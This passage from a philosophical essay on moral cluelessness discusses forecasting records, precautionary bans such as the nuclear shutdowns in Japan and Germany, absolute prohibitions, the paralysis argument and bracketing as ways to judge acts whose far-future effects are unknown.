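Whether such a date exists depends on how the unknown effects develop. Suppose one act is 10 points better while it lasts, and its unknown effects could add or subtract up to 1 point in the first year.

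| Size of the unknown effects in later years | When they could outweigh the 10 points |
|---|---|
| Grow by 5% a year | After about 8 years |
| Stay the same | After 10 years |
| Shrink by 5% a year | After about 14 years |
| Shrink by 20% a year | Never (they add up to at most 5) |

The commenter believed that his situation resembled the last row. He expected the effects of most acts to fade and become negligible after about 100 years. DiGiovanni pointed to ways the world might settle into a lasting condition within our lifetimes, for example through AI, so that a small influence now could decide between two enormously different futures. If those futures differ by 10¹⁷ points, a one in 10¹⁵ chance of deciding which one occurs is worth 100 points, ten times the known difference between the acts. The commenter replied that the chance would be astronomically small, and that without the act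 a similar outcome would probably become fixed slightly later anyway.

That reply is plausible for many acts, since other people often do what one person leaves undone. But it is a claim about how sensitive the far future is to small differences today, and a record of effects fading over a century can't establish it. As with the chicken's record, the conditions might change in exactly the period that matters.

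DiGiovanni also had some trouble with short-term comparisons. He first said that Occam's razor rules out our living in a simulation whose makers punish people for listening to music. He later noted that he wasn't sure he endorsed this, and that such strange hypotheses puzzle people who use exact probabilities at least as much. If he can't exclude them, he needs some other defence of even the one-minute comparison.

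Another competition entry, *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, accepts that no principle completely separates cluelessness from general scepticism. Someone who drops a rock expects it to fall, but she can't strictly exclude an alien swooping down to catch it. The essay instead uses the line to set aside consequences about which we can't even make meaningful guesses. These lie beyond a horizon and can't guide any choice, so the essay proposes that we decide by the consequences on the near side. A person who does this still cares equally about everyone. She leaves out the remote effects because she can't use them in deciding, much as she leaves out events she can't affect.

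DiGiovanni had already objected to a similar proposal on the grounds that an act's effects can be divided up in many ways. A donor might set aside everything except the lives that bednets save and conclude that she should give. She might also set aside everything except the possibility that her gift makes a future with vast numbers of happy people less likely, and conclude that she shouldn't. The essay answers that nobody can put a usable probability on that second effect, so it lies beyond the horizon. This does provide a test, but the test is only as clear as the distinction between a meaningful guess and an arbitrary one.

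Our actions can also affect what lies beyond the horizon. Suppose the doctor knows that a drug will improve her patient's heart by 5 points, while its effect on his lungs could be anywhere from −20 to 20. If she cares about his whole health, it would be strange to leave out the lungs because she can't judge the effect on them. The essay recommends pushing the horizon back wherever possible, which for one patient would mean ordering lung tests before she prescribes. Where no such test exists, the essay's view implies that she should decide by the heart alone.

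## What the record shows about far-reaching choices

Nobody has ever seen the total consequences of any act, so an agent who aims at the impartial good can't check them the way a doctor can check a patient's lungs by ordering tests. She has to look for a record in cases that are similar in some respect. She might look at earlier attempts to improve the distant future, at forecasts that somebody could check, or at how often people changed their minds as they learned more. Much of the disagreement is about which of these cases are similar enough.

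### The pessimistic induction

DiGiovanni thinks that we not only lack a record of success with far-reaching choices but also have evidence of past mistakes. People have repeatedly made discoveries that reversed their view of which acts make the world better, and he infers that they will probably make more. This argument is called the pessimistic induction, a name philosophers of science also use for the argument that present theories are probably false because most past ones were.

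His main historical case is the medieval longtermist in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, who overlooked the value of science. The longtermist had no concept of an industrial revolution, so better probabilities for the futures he could imagine would not have helped him. But he is an invented character. Real medieval rulers did convert people by force, and some probably thought they were saving souls for eternity. We can only guess what would have happened if they had funded science instead.

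A participant in *AMA* suggested gunpowder as another example. Chinese alchemists seem to have found it while looking for a way to live forever, and they could hardly have imagined modern warfare. Historians have documented the discovery and the guns, but the discovery's net effect is conjecture, because somebody else would probably have found gunpowder eventually, in which case the alchemists only made it available some unknown number of years earlier. Ben West replied that such examples are less compelling than they first appear, since research on how long historical influences last generally finds weaker effects than people imagine.

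### Two modern reversals

The best-documented modern case concerns farmed animals. Telling people that cows and pigs are intelligent seems a good way to reduce factory farming. But if the audience gives up beef and eats chicken instead, more animals may suffer, because chickens are so small. In round figures, a beef animal lives for 500 days and yields 250 kg of meat, which is 2 days of farmed life per kilogram. A chicken lives for 42 days and yields 2 kg, which is 21 days per kilogram. If someone gives up 50 kg of beef and replaces a share s of it with chicken, the change in days of farmed life is

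50 × (21s − 2)

This is an increase whenever s is above about 10 per cent. If she replaces half the beef, she adds 425 days.

Cows are much larger than chickens, and shoppers do partly replace one meat with another. But we can only estimate how far a particular campaign pushes people towards chicken, and we have to judge whether a day is as bad for a chicken as for a cow. We can only guess how the campaign will affect the way people treat animals in a hundred years. So the reversal is fairly convincing for the next few years but is little evidence about the total effect. It is still useful to know about, because campaigners can respond by asking people to give up chicken first.

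DiGiovanni's other main example is the early effort to warn people that advanced AI might escape human control. He thinks it may have backfired by encouraging people to found companies that build such AI and by making the technology sound exciting. Some of this influence is on record. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known early writers on the danger, had played a critical part in the decision to start the company and had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to speed up the development of general AI.

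That is one well-placed person's opinion, and it leaves open how much later similar companies would have appeared without the warnings. It also omits what the warnings achieved, such as creating a field of safety research. People who know this history well still disagree about whether the warnings did more good than harm, so I think the verdict has become doubtful but has not been reversed.

Other examples are arguments without observed effects to support them. Faster technological progress has generally been good for people, but it looks bad if its main effect is to bring advanced AI before anyone can make it safe. It may look good again if faster growth shortens the dangerous period. DiGiovanni also points to discoveries about scale. An altruist may start with global poverty, then notice that farmed animals outnumber people, that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and that future beings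 may outnumber them all. Each discovery leaves her estimate of the good she did unchanged, but makes that good a small part of the total.

### How much the reversals prove

In *AMA*, West objected that these are not really cases of unawareness. He thinks he came across the problem of small animals in an essay from 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the danger of drawing attention to a harmful technology in 2011. In his view, campaigners who ignored these risks had misjudged something they could already describe. DiGiovanni answered that the campaigners were only coarsely aware of the risks, and gave them too little weight because they hadn't pictured the particular ways things could go wrong.

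This reply is consistent with DiGiovanni's definition, under which coarse awareness counts as unawareness. But almost any bad estimate involves some detail that the estimator failed to picture, so the more cases he counts, the less they differ from the mistakes everyone makes about everyday choices.

West's experience suggests the opposite. When he joined the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible, people often talked about finding considerations that would change everything. They have mostly stopped, and he finds that today's discussions are more precise versions of those from 2016. He admits the movement's members may simply be bad at this kind of research. Another participant thought a young movement was the wrong place to look for evidence, and that people worried about the far future should examine what happened to plans made a thousand years ago.

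Nobody has a fair sample for either period. The examples come from people who were looking for reversals, and no one has listed all the far-reaching projects whose verdicts stayed the same. Without that count, neither the 3/n rule nor any other method can estimate a failure rate. Grant and Quiggin's historical induction supports expecting further discoveries, but not that any particular share of them will reverse a verdict.

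Even a known rate of reversal would not take us all the way to DiGiovanni's conclusion. Suppose k important discoveries are still to come, and each one independently reverses the current verdict with probability f. Today's verdict will match the final one if the number of reversals is even, which has the probability

(1 + (1 − 2f)^k) ÷ 2

| Chance that a discovery reverses the verdict | 1 discovery to come | 5 to come | 20 to come |
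|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 91% | 72% |
| 10% | 90% | 66% | 51% |
| 30% | 70% | 50.5% | barely above 50% |

The figure approaches 50 per cent but never falls below it as long as f is less than one half. In this model, a bad record weakens the current verdict but doesn't make it worthless, and someone with exact probabilities would still follow it. DiGiovanni has to add that we can't estimate f, k or the size of the effects without arbitrary choices, and that the discoveries may not be independent. The past reversals partly support that claim but don't establish it.

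### How far ahead people can forecast

Forecasters offer the best evidence that people can judge matters they don't fully understand. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) recounts that the American government funded a tournament in 2010 in which teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining probability judgements about world events. Most questions had an answer within about a year. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, which recruited thousands of volunteers.

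The team used the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave a probability of p to what actually happened scores 2 × (1 − p)², so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015), the best 2 per cent of volunteers in the first year averaged 0.25 and the rest 0.37, which are the scores someone would get by always giving the right answer about 65 and 57 per cent respectively. The lead of the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, grew in later years, which suggests that their first-year scores weren't just luck. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the most accurate forecasters benefited from training in probability and from working in teams, and that they spent more time deliberating and revising.

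These results are evidence against the view that a judgement is worthless unless it rests on a complete model. But the questions were relatively easy because they had yes-or-no answers. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) points out that estimating an open-ended quantity, such as the cost of a railway, is harder, and that real decisions probably involve such estimates more often.

Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they reach, but the rate of decline varies widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) cites Tetlock and Gardner's suggestion that geopolitical forecasts reach their limit after about five years. Moore's law, which predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate, was a good guide for nearly 50 years. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes a study in which 38 to 39 per cent of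 technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more. In another study, forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80 per cent correct for computers and communications and less than about 50 per cent correct in every other field. These percentages don't show whether the forecasters did better than chance, because that depends on how specific their predictions were.

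In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examines past forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concludes that it is hard to learn much from them, because the forecasters were often too vague to be proved wrong and rarely said how confident they were.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) tests forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The outcomes were known by 2022. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly but do sometimes change, which gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists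 beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy fell faster on subjects where expertise had given no short-term advantage.

The result on nuclear weapons suggests that knowledge of mechanisms can remain useful for decades, but the result was fragile. The specialists' lead grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had obtained the bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. They acknowledge small samples, a crude test of who counted as an expert, a flawed probability scale and too little time for participants to think, and they offer the study as a starting point for further work.

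In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

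| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

They made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So a general correction for optimism or pessimism about technology would have improved some forecasts and made others worse.

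Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both formulas would fail when a trend breaks.

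The institute had also hoped to learn whom to trust about the long-term risks. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's beliefs about risks by 2100. Neither optimists nor pessimists about human extinction can therefore cite this record against the other, at least until more questions have answers in 2030.

### Forecasting an event and valuing an act

An agent could be an excellent forecaster and still not know whether her acts do good. The difference in value between acts A and B is

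the sum, over outcomes o, of [P(o given A) − P(o given B)] × V(o)

Forecasters estimate how likely an outcome is, given what people will actually do. Their scores don't test the difference in brackets, because we only see what happens after one of the two acts, and they don't test V(o). Suppose a campaign lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 9.9 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, we would need about 1.4 million histories with the campaign and as many without it.

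DiGiovanni adds that geopolitical questions depend on people acting under familiar social pressures, whereas the value of the far future may not. He notes that superforecasters' probabilities for AI risks differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate, which we wouldn't expect if their intuitions already accounted for the main mechanisms.

Some advocates of forecasting share part of this worry. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock and two co-authors, 2022) says that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The paper proposes also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. This may improve a debate long before the outcome is known, but a group with a shared blind spot could score well.

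### Reformers whose acts still look good

An optimist can point to people who knew less than we do but still acted well. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, imagines "an effective altruist in the year 1800" who could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or computers, but might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone were worth promoting. Tomasik thinks these may have been close to the best choices then and may still be among the best now. Nick Beckstead makes a related case for "broad" approaches, such as better education and government, which help people deal with whatever problems arise. "Targeted" approaches prepare for one particular problem, so they require someone to have thought of it.

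Real reformers fit the pattern too. The campaigners who persuaded Britain to abolish its slave trade in 1807 could not have predicted the next two centuries, yet hardly anyone now thinks they were wrong to campaign.

How much this shows depends partly on who chose the examples. We know how the last two centuries went, so we can pick the causes that did well. An altruist in 1800 might just as sincerely have supported colonial rule as a way of spreading civilisation. A fair test would count the successes among all the causes that thoughtful people supported at the time, including the ones that now embarrass us.

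We also judge these people by our own limited awareness. Their acts look good given what has occurred to us so far and about two centuries of consequences. If peace and science helped bring about a technology that ruins the future, the altruist of 1800 did harm on balance, and we wouldn't know it yet. Abolition was surely right, but people had strong reasons to oppose slavery that didn't depend on what abolition would lead to centuries later.

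This objection has less force against the pessimist. He also uses today's views to decide that the medieval longtermist was wrong, but unlike the optimist, he doesn't need those views to be correct. If people first think an act good and later think it bad, at least one verdict was mistaken, so changes of mind show that verdicts are unreliable even if nobody knows the truth.

DiGiovanni accepts that the reformers provide some evidence, but he thinks it is weak because the mechanisms that made peace and reflection beneficial after 1800 were human needs and social forces, which stayed much the same throughout the period. If other mechanisms determine most of the value of the far future, he argues, this evidence is one more mild sweetening. One advantage of broad approaches is that improving people's ability to notice mistakes helps with problems nobody has named. But again, we can't tell from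 the last two centuries whether it helps with more good projects than bad ones over all time.

### Estimating what is missing from further search

West proposes measuring unawareness instead of arguing about examples. His essay *Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats unawareness as unfinished thinking and suggests that an agent should look at how much her estimate has changed as she thought longer. If each new consideration changes it less than the last, she can reasonably expect little further change.

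Let v be her current estimate of how much better one act is than another, and let R be the total of the squared changes she still expects. If she can't predict the direction of those changes, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that endless further thought would reverse her verdict:

P(reversal) ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + v² ÷ R)

Suppose v is 10 and her last four revisions moved the estimate by 40, 20, 10 and 5 points. The limit depends on what she expects next.

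| Expected further revisions | R | Upper limit on the chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Each half the size of the one before | 8.3 | 8% |
| Ten more of 5 points each | 250 | 71% |
| Ten more of 20 points each | 4,000 | 98% |

She has good reason to act on her estimate in the first case. In the last case, the inequality gives her almost no reassurance, although it doesn't show that a reversal is likely.

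Chess engines do something similar. Stockfish, the leading engine, stops searching based partly on how often its top-ranked move has changed. In West's example, it switches from a knight move to a bishop move on the 16th round of search, so it keeps searching. It switches back on the 18th round, still ranks the knight move first on the 20th, and plays it. The engine thus applies a kind of pessimistic induction to itself, which sometimes leads it to stop searching and move.

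A commenter objected that engines can trust such rules because people have tuned them on enormous numbers of games, and that they can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West replied that the inequality holds for any distribution, but agreed that the estimate of R deserves some scepticism. This concession is important because R includes everything the agent hasn't thought of.

West expects R to shrink because people tend to consider the most important points first. Someone choosing between two research projects thinks early on about how useful the results would be, and only much later about which project her friend Bob finds cooler. If Bob becomes an influential politician, his opinion might have mattered most. West accepts this, and claims only that the chooser was right to put Bob last given what she believed about the world. Her estimate may therefore settle because she has run out of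 ideas, and she couldn't tell this apart from approaching the truth.

The method also covers only conclusions a person could have reached from facts she already had. West thinks the most convincing reversals came from facts that nobody knew at the time, and he treats those as ordinary uncertainty. Someone in 1800 could have thought until her estimate stopped changing and still had no idea of nuclear weapons. Within these limits, the proposal improves on trading anecdotes. Altruists could record their estimates as they investigate a question, and if the revisions stayed large, DiGiovanni would have much better evidence than he has now.

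### Presuming that near-term value lasts

Another essay from *Cluelessness Critiques Week* argues that, for some acts, we should presume that good near-term effects will lead to a good overall outcome. If A is better than B in the near term, then A is better overall unless the later effects favour B by more than A's early lead. The essay claims only that certain acts are built in a way that makes such a reversal less likely.

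The essay's example is education. Someone who learns to read can use the skill to learn other things, carry it from one job to another and notice her own mistakes, so the early benefit tends to lead to others. People also influence what happens afterwards. Even selfish people want to avoid disasters that would hurt them or their children, and they have no similar motive to remove good effects. The essay infers that later events will remove more of the harm than of the good.

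A commenter replied that education may help people who are speeding up AI as much as those trying to make it safe, and may help a future civilisation spread animal suffering beyond the Earth. The essay's author answered that some teaching is less neutral, such as teaching people to recognise their own biases. But the author called the pressure against catastrophe very weak and was not sure that the whole argument was a full justification.

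The argument about motives works best when the people who could prevent a harm are the ones who would suffer it. Factory farming grew enormously during the twentieth century, while schooling spread and people became richer. The animals suffered, and most of the people who could have stopped it gained cheaper meat. Anyone who values all beings equally has to count such harms in full. Like the animals, future people can't put pressure on us. The presumption is therefore much more plausible for a school's effect on its pupils than for its effect on everyone who will ever live.

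## Whether prohibitions meet the two conditions

Someone who can't say what would be best for everyone who will ever live may still be sure that some acts are wrong. Whether she needs understanding and a record of success to justify a prohibition depends on why she holds it. A doctor might refuse to give experimental drugs without consent because she thinks the rule prevents deaths. That is a claim about results, and unawareness can undermine it as it can any other such claim. If she instead follows the rule because patients have a right to decide what happens to their bodies, she would keep it even if more patients died as a result. Many doctors would give both reasons, so they would still have a reason for the rule if they lost one of them.

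### Bans held for their results

People who may no longer do one thing usually do something else. The benefit of a ban is therefore

harm from the banned act − harm from whatever replaces it

Suppose a pesticide kills 10 people a year. If farmers switch to one that kills 4, banning the first saves 6 lives a year. If they switch to one that kills 15 in a way nobody has studied, the ban causes 5 more deaths a year. So a regulator can know a great deal about the first pesticide and still be wrong about whether banning it will save lives.

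Most of the case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* concern people who had a warning and did nothing. The 2013 volume also includes Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study of the opposite mistake, unnecessary regulation, which critics of precaution often say will be common if regulators act on incomplete evidence. According to the website Irish Environment, the study covered 88 alleged false alarms and found only four genuine ones: swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. In about 30 cases there was evidence of a real risk. In the rest, either nobody could yet say whether there was a risk, or people had defined the risk badly.

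Only 4 of the 88 cases, less than 5 per cent, were found to be false alarms, but about 54 remained unsettled. False alarms make up 12 per cent of the roughly 34 settled cases, and would make up 66 per cent of all 88 if every unsettled case proved false. The sample also consists of regulations that somebody had attacked as needless. It can show that critics of precaution often pick bad examples, but measuring how often bans succeed would require a list of all bans. Even where the risk was real, a ban may have done more harm than good, because the replacement may have been worse.

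Some alarms did turn out to be false. American regulators proposed banning saccharin in 1977 because rats that ate large amounts developed bladder tumours. Researchers discovered the mistake when they learned that the tumours came from a process in rats' urine that doesn't occur in people. In 1976 more than 40 million Americans were vaccinated as a precaution against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and about one in 100,000 of them developed a paralysing nerve disease as a result.

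The ban on CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, was much more successful. Chemists worked out in 1974 how these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to restrict them in 1987. According to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), this prevented some 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. It also reduced greenhouse gases by the equivalent of 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over two decades. Governments had a well-supported mechanism to act on, though no long record of worldwide chemical bans. However, manufacturers switched partly to gases that spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those too.

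### Two nuclear shutdowns

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating and power companies burned fossil fuels instead. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists could estimate how much higher prices add to deaths in the cold because the price rise came from the shutdown, not from the weather or people's health.

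Neidell and colleagues concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. In a summary of the work, they put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and projected deaths from radiation at 130. They thought deaths from the higher prices would probably exceed the two combined within four years, if their estimates held for the whole country. That would take about 340 deaths a year. More than a million people die in Japan every year, so nobody would notice an extra 340 without statistical analysis.

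This comparison doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the accident had already happened and closing the other reactors could only prevent future ones. If another accident would also kill 1,362 people, the shutdown saves lives on balance only if it prevents one about every four years, which seems very unlikely. If another accident might kill 100,000, eliminating a yearly risk of one in 300 would be roughly enough. The answer therefore depends on how likely the worst accidents are, and the deaths in cold weather can't be used to estimate that. When Neidell and colleagues published the paper in 2021, with a new title, they left the comparison with the accident out of the abstract. The evacuation was itself a precaution, and it accounts for nine-tenths of the deaths they attributed to the accident.

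Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power-plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and put the total cost of the closures at about $12 billion a year. The published version lowered the cost to €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from early deaths. They concluded that policymakers would have thought the closures worthwhile only if they had considerably overestimated the danger of an accident.

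Officials in the two countries made different kinds of mistake. German officials could have predicted that coal plants would run more, and it was well known that coal smoke kills people, so unawareness explains little of the harm there. In Japan the harm came through electricity bills and cold bedrooms, which are easier to overlook when listing the effects of closing a reactor. Officials in both countries were refraining from something dangerous, but they still needed to know what would happen instead. A prohibition is no easier to justify by its results than a requirement to act.

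These figures also cover only a few decades. A shutdown may affect which countries can still build reactors in a century, how fast the climate warms and who has the materials for nuclear weapons. Even if the German closures had saved 1,100 lives a year, we could not tell from forty more years of hospital records whether closing the plants was better overall for everyone who will ever live.

### A prohibition that needs only a mechanism

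A 2026 competition entry argues that some prohibitions nevertheless meet a suitable version of DiGiovanni's conditions, even for the distant future. Its example is unchecked greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists understand how these warm the planet, raise sea levels and ruin harvests, so the understanding condition holds. The author thinks the record condition doesn't apply, because it concerns whether people have succeeded at finding the best act, and someone who obeys a prohibition isn't trying to find it.

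The author first has to explain why the enormous unknown value of the far future doesn't outweigh the harm from warming. The author answers that we have duties to whoever will exist, but no duty to bring anyone into existence. Future people whom a policy leaves hungry therefore have a claim against us, but nobody has a complaint if the policy means that a trillion happy people are never born. On this view, no amount of happiness among extra people can outweigh a serious harm to those who will live. This holds even though different energy policies lead to the births of different people, because we owe the duty to whoever ends up existing.

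This removes much of what we are clueless about, but it also implies that if everyone freely chose to have no children and humanity died out painlessly, nobody would have been wronged. The author accepts this and adds that any realistic extinction would kill people who do have claims.

But future harms still count in full, and many of them are unknown. The author concedes that we can't compare how badly people would fare under different hostile AIs or tyrants. Cutting emissions changes the economy and the balance of power between countries, so it too could make such outcomes more or less likely. Suppose unchecked warming does 50 points of harm and cutting emissions does anywhere from 5 to 80, counting effects nobody has thought of. An agent who wants the least total harm then can't compare the two options.

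The author replies that the duty requires only a serious harm that we can foresee through a mechanism we understand, and an available policy that avoids it. An agent can meet this requirement without a record of success, but that is because she is now asking whether she would be doing a particular kind of wrong, rather than which policy leads to less harm overall. The author insists that this is still an impartial concern for others, and it may well be, but it doesn't involve predicting that the overall outcome will be better.

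### Prohibitions held for their own sake

DiGiovanni accepts prohibitions of this second kind. He held that conscience forbids the commenter to torture his family and friends, even though the impartial good doesn't rank this below giving $100 to a charity for shrimp. The commenter had estimated that the gift would prevent as much suffering as 6,390 years of disabling human pain. DiGiovanni didn't find this lack of a ranking surprising, because adding up welfare across the whole cosmos is such an unusual way to evaluate a choice.

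The two conditions don't apply to the reason for prohibiting torture. Torture is wrong because of what the torturer does to the victim, and he can know what that is without a theory of the next million years. A record of good results is also irrelevant, because people who object to torture in itself would still object if historians showed that it had, on average, made later centuries happier.

Prohibitions like this leave most choices open. The commenter's conscience rules out torturing anyone, but it doesn't determine whether he should give his $100 to a shrimp charity, give it to a children's charity, or spend it on dinner.

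### Knowing whether an act breaks the rule

Even a rule held for its own sake is useful only if people can tell what it forbids. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander can stop him only by shooting him, but isn't sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Shooting him may be permissible if he is, but an absolute rule against killing innocent people forbids it if he is innocent.

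The rule can't forbid every act with some chance of killing an innocent person, because nearly all acts have some chance of that, including driving to work. So suppose it forbids shooting only when the chance of innocence is above 5 per cent. Now there are two skiers on two slopes, each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The bystander may shoot either. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

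1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.8 per cent

so she may not shoot both. The rule then permits each of two acts and forbids the pair, and Jackson and Smith think that any threshold leads to this kind of trouble.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the agent owes a duty to each person separately, so the threshold applies to each shot and never to the pair. This fits how doctors treat consent. If each of 100 patients has a 1 per cent chance of having misunderstood the form, the chance that at least one did is 63 per cent. The doctor may still treat them all, because she has good reason to think of each patient that he or she agreed.

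Unawareness is harder to deal with than a low probability, because no threshold helps an agent who hasn't thought of the possibility. In Vienna in the 1840s, doctors went straight from dissecting corpses to delivering babies, and many of the mothers died of an infection the doctors had carried on their hands. The doctors would have accepted a rule against killing their patients, but it hadn't occurred to them that they were doing so.

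A person can apply rules against deliberate acts while unaware of a great deal, but rules against causing harm require more knowledge. Whether someone has killed a patient depends on the effects of what she did, some of which she may never have conceived of. Lying depends mainly on what a person believes and means to convey, which she usually knows. Torture is similar because it is deliberate, so nobody commits it through effects she is unaware of.

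### The paralysis argument

William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) that, once we count distant effects, a general duty not to cause harm forbids almost everything. When the doctor drives to the hospital, she slightly changes the traffic, and so changes when some couples conceive. Different children are born, and after a few generations much of the population is different. Some of these people will cause fatal accidents that would not otherwise have happened, and others will prevent deaths that would have.

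Suppose the drive eventually leads to 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. Someone who cares only about the total can ignore both. But most people who believe in a duty not to harm think that it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If causing a death counts twice as much, the distant effects of the drive come to

1,000 − 2 × 1,000 = −1,000

and the one patient she might save that morning makes hardly any difference. If she stays in bed, people will die as well, but she will have allowed those deaths and not caused them. She should apparently do as little as possible for the rest of her life.

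Admitting that the numbers are rough doesn't help much. If the drive causes between 900 and 1,100 deaths and prevents between 900 and 1,100, and causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the total is between −1,300 and −700, which still clearly favors doing nothing. Without the extra weight on causing harm, the total would be between −200 and 200, which would leave the comparison open.

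The competition entry on emissions replies that a duty not to harm applies only to harms the agent can describe. We can say how emissions will hurt whoever lives later, because we know what happens when harvests fail. The doctor can't describe any harm her drive will do, and knows only that some deaths and some rescues will follow it. The entry holds that the duty doesn't cover the drive's distant effects, but doesn't conclude that the drive is permissible as far as those effects go. A sceptic could answer that "about 1,000 people will die because of this" is already a disturbing description of harm.

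Another possible reply is that most of these deaths depend on the free choices of other people. If a driver who is born because of the doctor's journey kills someone while drunk in 2150, we would normally hold him responsible rather than the doctor. This reply covers many of the deaths but not all, since changes in who is born will also affect who catches a disease or is standing under a falling tree.

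One can also look at the risk to each person in advance. As far as anyone can tell, the doctor's drive is as likely to save a given stranger as to kill him, so he has no reason to ask her to stay at home. This reasoning works for people who are already alive, but it is less clear what to say about those who will exist only if she drives.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different solution, which is to accept that we should devote our lives to improving the long-run future. If an act is expected to do enough good in the far future, that good outweighs the harm, even when harm counts double. In the example, the drive would have to prevent more than 2,000 deaths for every 1,000 it caused. This solution requires us to know which acts benefit the far future, and DiGiovanni thinks nobody knows this. Anyone who accepts his argument has to rely on one of the other replies or give up the extra weight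 on causing harm.

The argument doesn't affect narrower prohibitions, such as the one against torture. Driving to work isn't torture, whatever it leads to in 2150, and neither is anything else on the doctor's normal schedule. She would have to stay in bed only if she had a duty that covered every death her acts lead to, by any route.

### Setting aside what one can't judge

People often respond to such arguments by saying that we should decide by the effects we can judge and leave out the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a theory called bracketing. Its example is a choice between a charity that protects children from malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. Future generations get −100 if natural resources run out and 50 otherwise. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 with a donation to the wish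 charity, but could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 with one to the malaria charity, because children who survive may add to the population.

| Who is affected | Malaria charity | Wish charity |
|---|---|---|
| A child who might catch malaria | 10 | 0 |
| A sick child who has a wish | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations | −70 to 5 | 5 |
| Everyone | −60 to 15 | 6 |

The two donations are incomparable if we count everyone. If we count only the two children, the malaria charity is better by 10 to 1, so under bracketing we should choose it. The rule is to find the groups of beneficiaries for whom we can compare the acts' total effects, and keep only the groups to which we can't add anybody without losing the comparison. If one act is better for all the groups we keep, we should choose it.

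The theory looks at groups rather than at one person at a time, and this can change which act it favours. Suppose act A gives Ann 1 point and gives 10 points to either Bob or Carl, while act B gives 20 points to either Bob or Carl. We don't know which man each act would favour, only that A and B would favour different men. We therefore can't say which act is better for Bob or for Carl. If we set each of them aside, only Ann remains, and we choose A. Yet B is certain to produce 20 points and A only 11. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the version with groups, which always agrees with a comparison of totals when one can be made.

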